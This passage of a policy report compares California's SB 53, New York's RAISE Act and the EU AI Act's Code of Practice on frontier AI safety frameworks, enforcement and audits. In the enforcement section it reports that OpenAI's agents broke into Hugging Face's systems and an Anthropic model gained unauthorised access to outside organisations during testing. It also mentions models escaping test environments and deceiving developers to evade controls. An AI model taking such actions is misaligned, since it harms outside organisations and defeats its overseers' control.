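New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost a similar audit requirement. As first enacted, it required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier text with one modelled on California's law and does not require an audit.

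New York and California now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's enforcement is stricter. Its penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and write more detailed rules.

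Both laws apply only to models above the same computing threshold, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027. Congress could also override the state laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

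### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by using another suitable method. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

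The Code requires more than the American laws. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. OpenAI has not published its internal forecasts for Astra, but under the Code a regulator would see such estimates in advance.

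Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Before a model goes on the market, they must send the AI Office a report that justifies this finding and describes the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The company still makes the judgement, but the AI Office can challenge it.

When a signatory changes its framework, it must explain how and why in a changelog, and the new version must still be at least "state-of-the-art". This gives the AI Office a basis, which California's Attorney General lacks, for objecting to a weaker version. The Code also states that its provisions should be read in light of their purpose, which would make it harder to defend a narrow reading like the one OpenAI relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex. But this principle applies to the Code, not to the wording of each company's framework.

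Independent checks are limited. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), qualified outside evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless the company has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find such evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators study only the model. The company itself reviews whether it obeyed its framework, at least every 12 months, and must record any lapses and the reasons for them.

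| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| Limits on changing it | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Same as California | Must stay state of the art, with a changelog |
| Independent check of compliance | None required | None required | None required; outsiders test models, with exceptions |
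| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of yearly sales |

Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, a $1 million penalty would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3 percent of annual sales would be $600 million.

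### A legal framework beside the voluntary one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes the company's safeguards, its response to safety incidents, and how it evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

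OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves the same purpose in California and the EU, leaves out the misalignment safeguards at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If it is the only framework that counts under SB 53, omitting those safeguards in future might break OpenAI's voluntary policy but not the law.

Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic therefore has detailed commitments that it says are voluntary and a legal document that leaves it wide discretion. She fears that other companies will do the same if the one with the strongest reputation for safety treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

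Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it would make such commitments harder to drop. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes a post in which the company said the law ensured that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, Anthropic openly removed the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy and explained why. SB 53 would have required no more than that, even if the policy had been the company's legal framework.

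There are reasonable arguments for keeping two documents. Anthropic praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility" in how developers implement safety measures, and OpenAI says it will keep using its Preparedness Framework where its practices go beyond the law. A company that risked a fine for every missed goal would probably set fewer ambitious ones. The definitions of harm also differ. OpenAI's voluntary policy concerns harm to thousands of people, while SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50.

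These arguments are more convincing for experimental goals than for safeguards that a company already has and intends to keep, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for models that can help make biological weapons. Anthropic could write those protections into its legal document with little added burden.

It is also unclear whether a company can exempt its voluntary policy from the law by publishing a second document. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which arguably describes the voluntary policies too. The law also bans any misleading statement by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have followed a voluntary policy could still be illegal.

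### What the grades measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored low, from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

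The researchers also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, for a total of 54 percent. A company could therefore score three times the median just by copying practices its competitors had already adopted. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best score was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

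The study measures what companies have written rather than what they have done, which Stelling and colleagues list among its limitations. They also say that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may get a low grade for a vague framework that it follows fully. Precise rules make a breach easier to see, but a company may still break them, as xAI most likely did with Grok Code Fast 1.

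The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas. It covers written policy and some conduct, such as which companies had outsiders test a model before release. In its governance comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public safety framework for three companies. The index can show that a company did less testing than its competitors, but not necessarily that it did less than it had promised.

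Direct evidence on compliance is much scarcer. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain, according to Gallagher. It also found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. Groups such as the Midas Project compare the companies' rules with their public documents and announcements. This can reveal a missing report or a score above a limit, but not whether a security control worked or what a safety committee knew when it approved a release.

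### Enforcement up to December 2026

No public enforcement action appears to have followed the complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself, and the Attorney General may be looking into the complaint privately. A court would have to decide which document counts as OpenAI's framework and whether its wording required the missing safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

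The European Commission has gone further, in response to incidents during testing rather than a disputed threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

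On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

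OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model are due during development, so a broad research exemption could leave the Commission unable to check them until the model is on the market. The Code covers development before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's powers under the Act.

SB 53 might not have required a report of either incident. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to bring it out.

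### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on what a developer's employees can tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

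The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public does not know what information the researchers shared or which rules covered it, and so cannot tell which account is right. Developers need to protect some secrets, including details of their security and of dangerous capabilities. But if employees think they could be fired for misjudging what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably say less, which would make the evaluator's report less useful.

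The new laws offer little protection to employees who speak to outside evaluators. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, or particular people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, though other employment laws might. The EU Code protects independent evaluators from retaliation for their tests and publications, but not employees who speak to them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had warned that whistleblower protection was a gap in European law, and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel.

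### Independent audits and government standards

An auditor with access to internal records could answer questions that outsiders cannot, such as whether OpenAI had written a standard for Critical models before it resumed training. Gallagher argues that the current laws create accountability "on paper" but no way to check it. Anthropic promised a yearly outside review, but the review could remain private.

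California's abandoned requirement would have filled part of this gap by having auditors check every year whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the duty would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. A new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is starting to develop ways to carry out such checks.

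An audit's usefulness is limited by the rules it tests. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit of its Frontier Compliance Framework because the framework is easy to comply with. She contrasts this with financial auditing in the United States, where an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the audited company, writes the accounting rules. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

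Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes the opposite view. By Gallagher's account, Ball considers it a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes no standards, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know which ones are best. Ball thinks technologists should lead instead. The developers' experience partly supports him. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice within a few months, and a legislature that had written that threshold into law would have had to keep amending it.

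But Ball's argument about who should write the rules is not an argument against checking whether companies follow them. An auditor could have checked OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex against OpenAI's own framework without any government deciding what that framework should contain.
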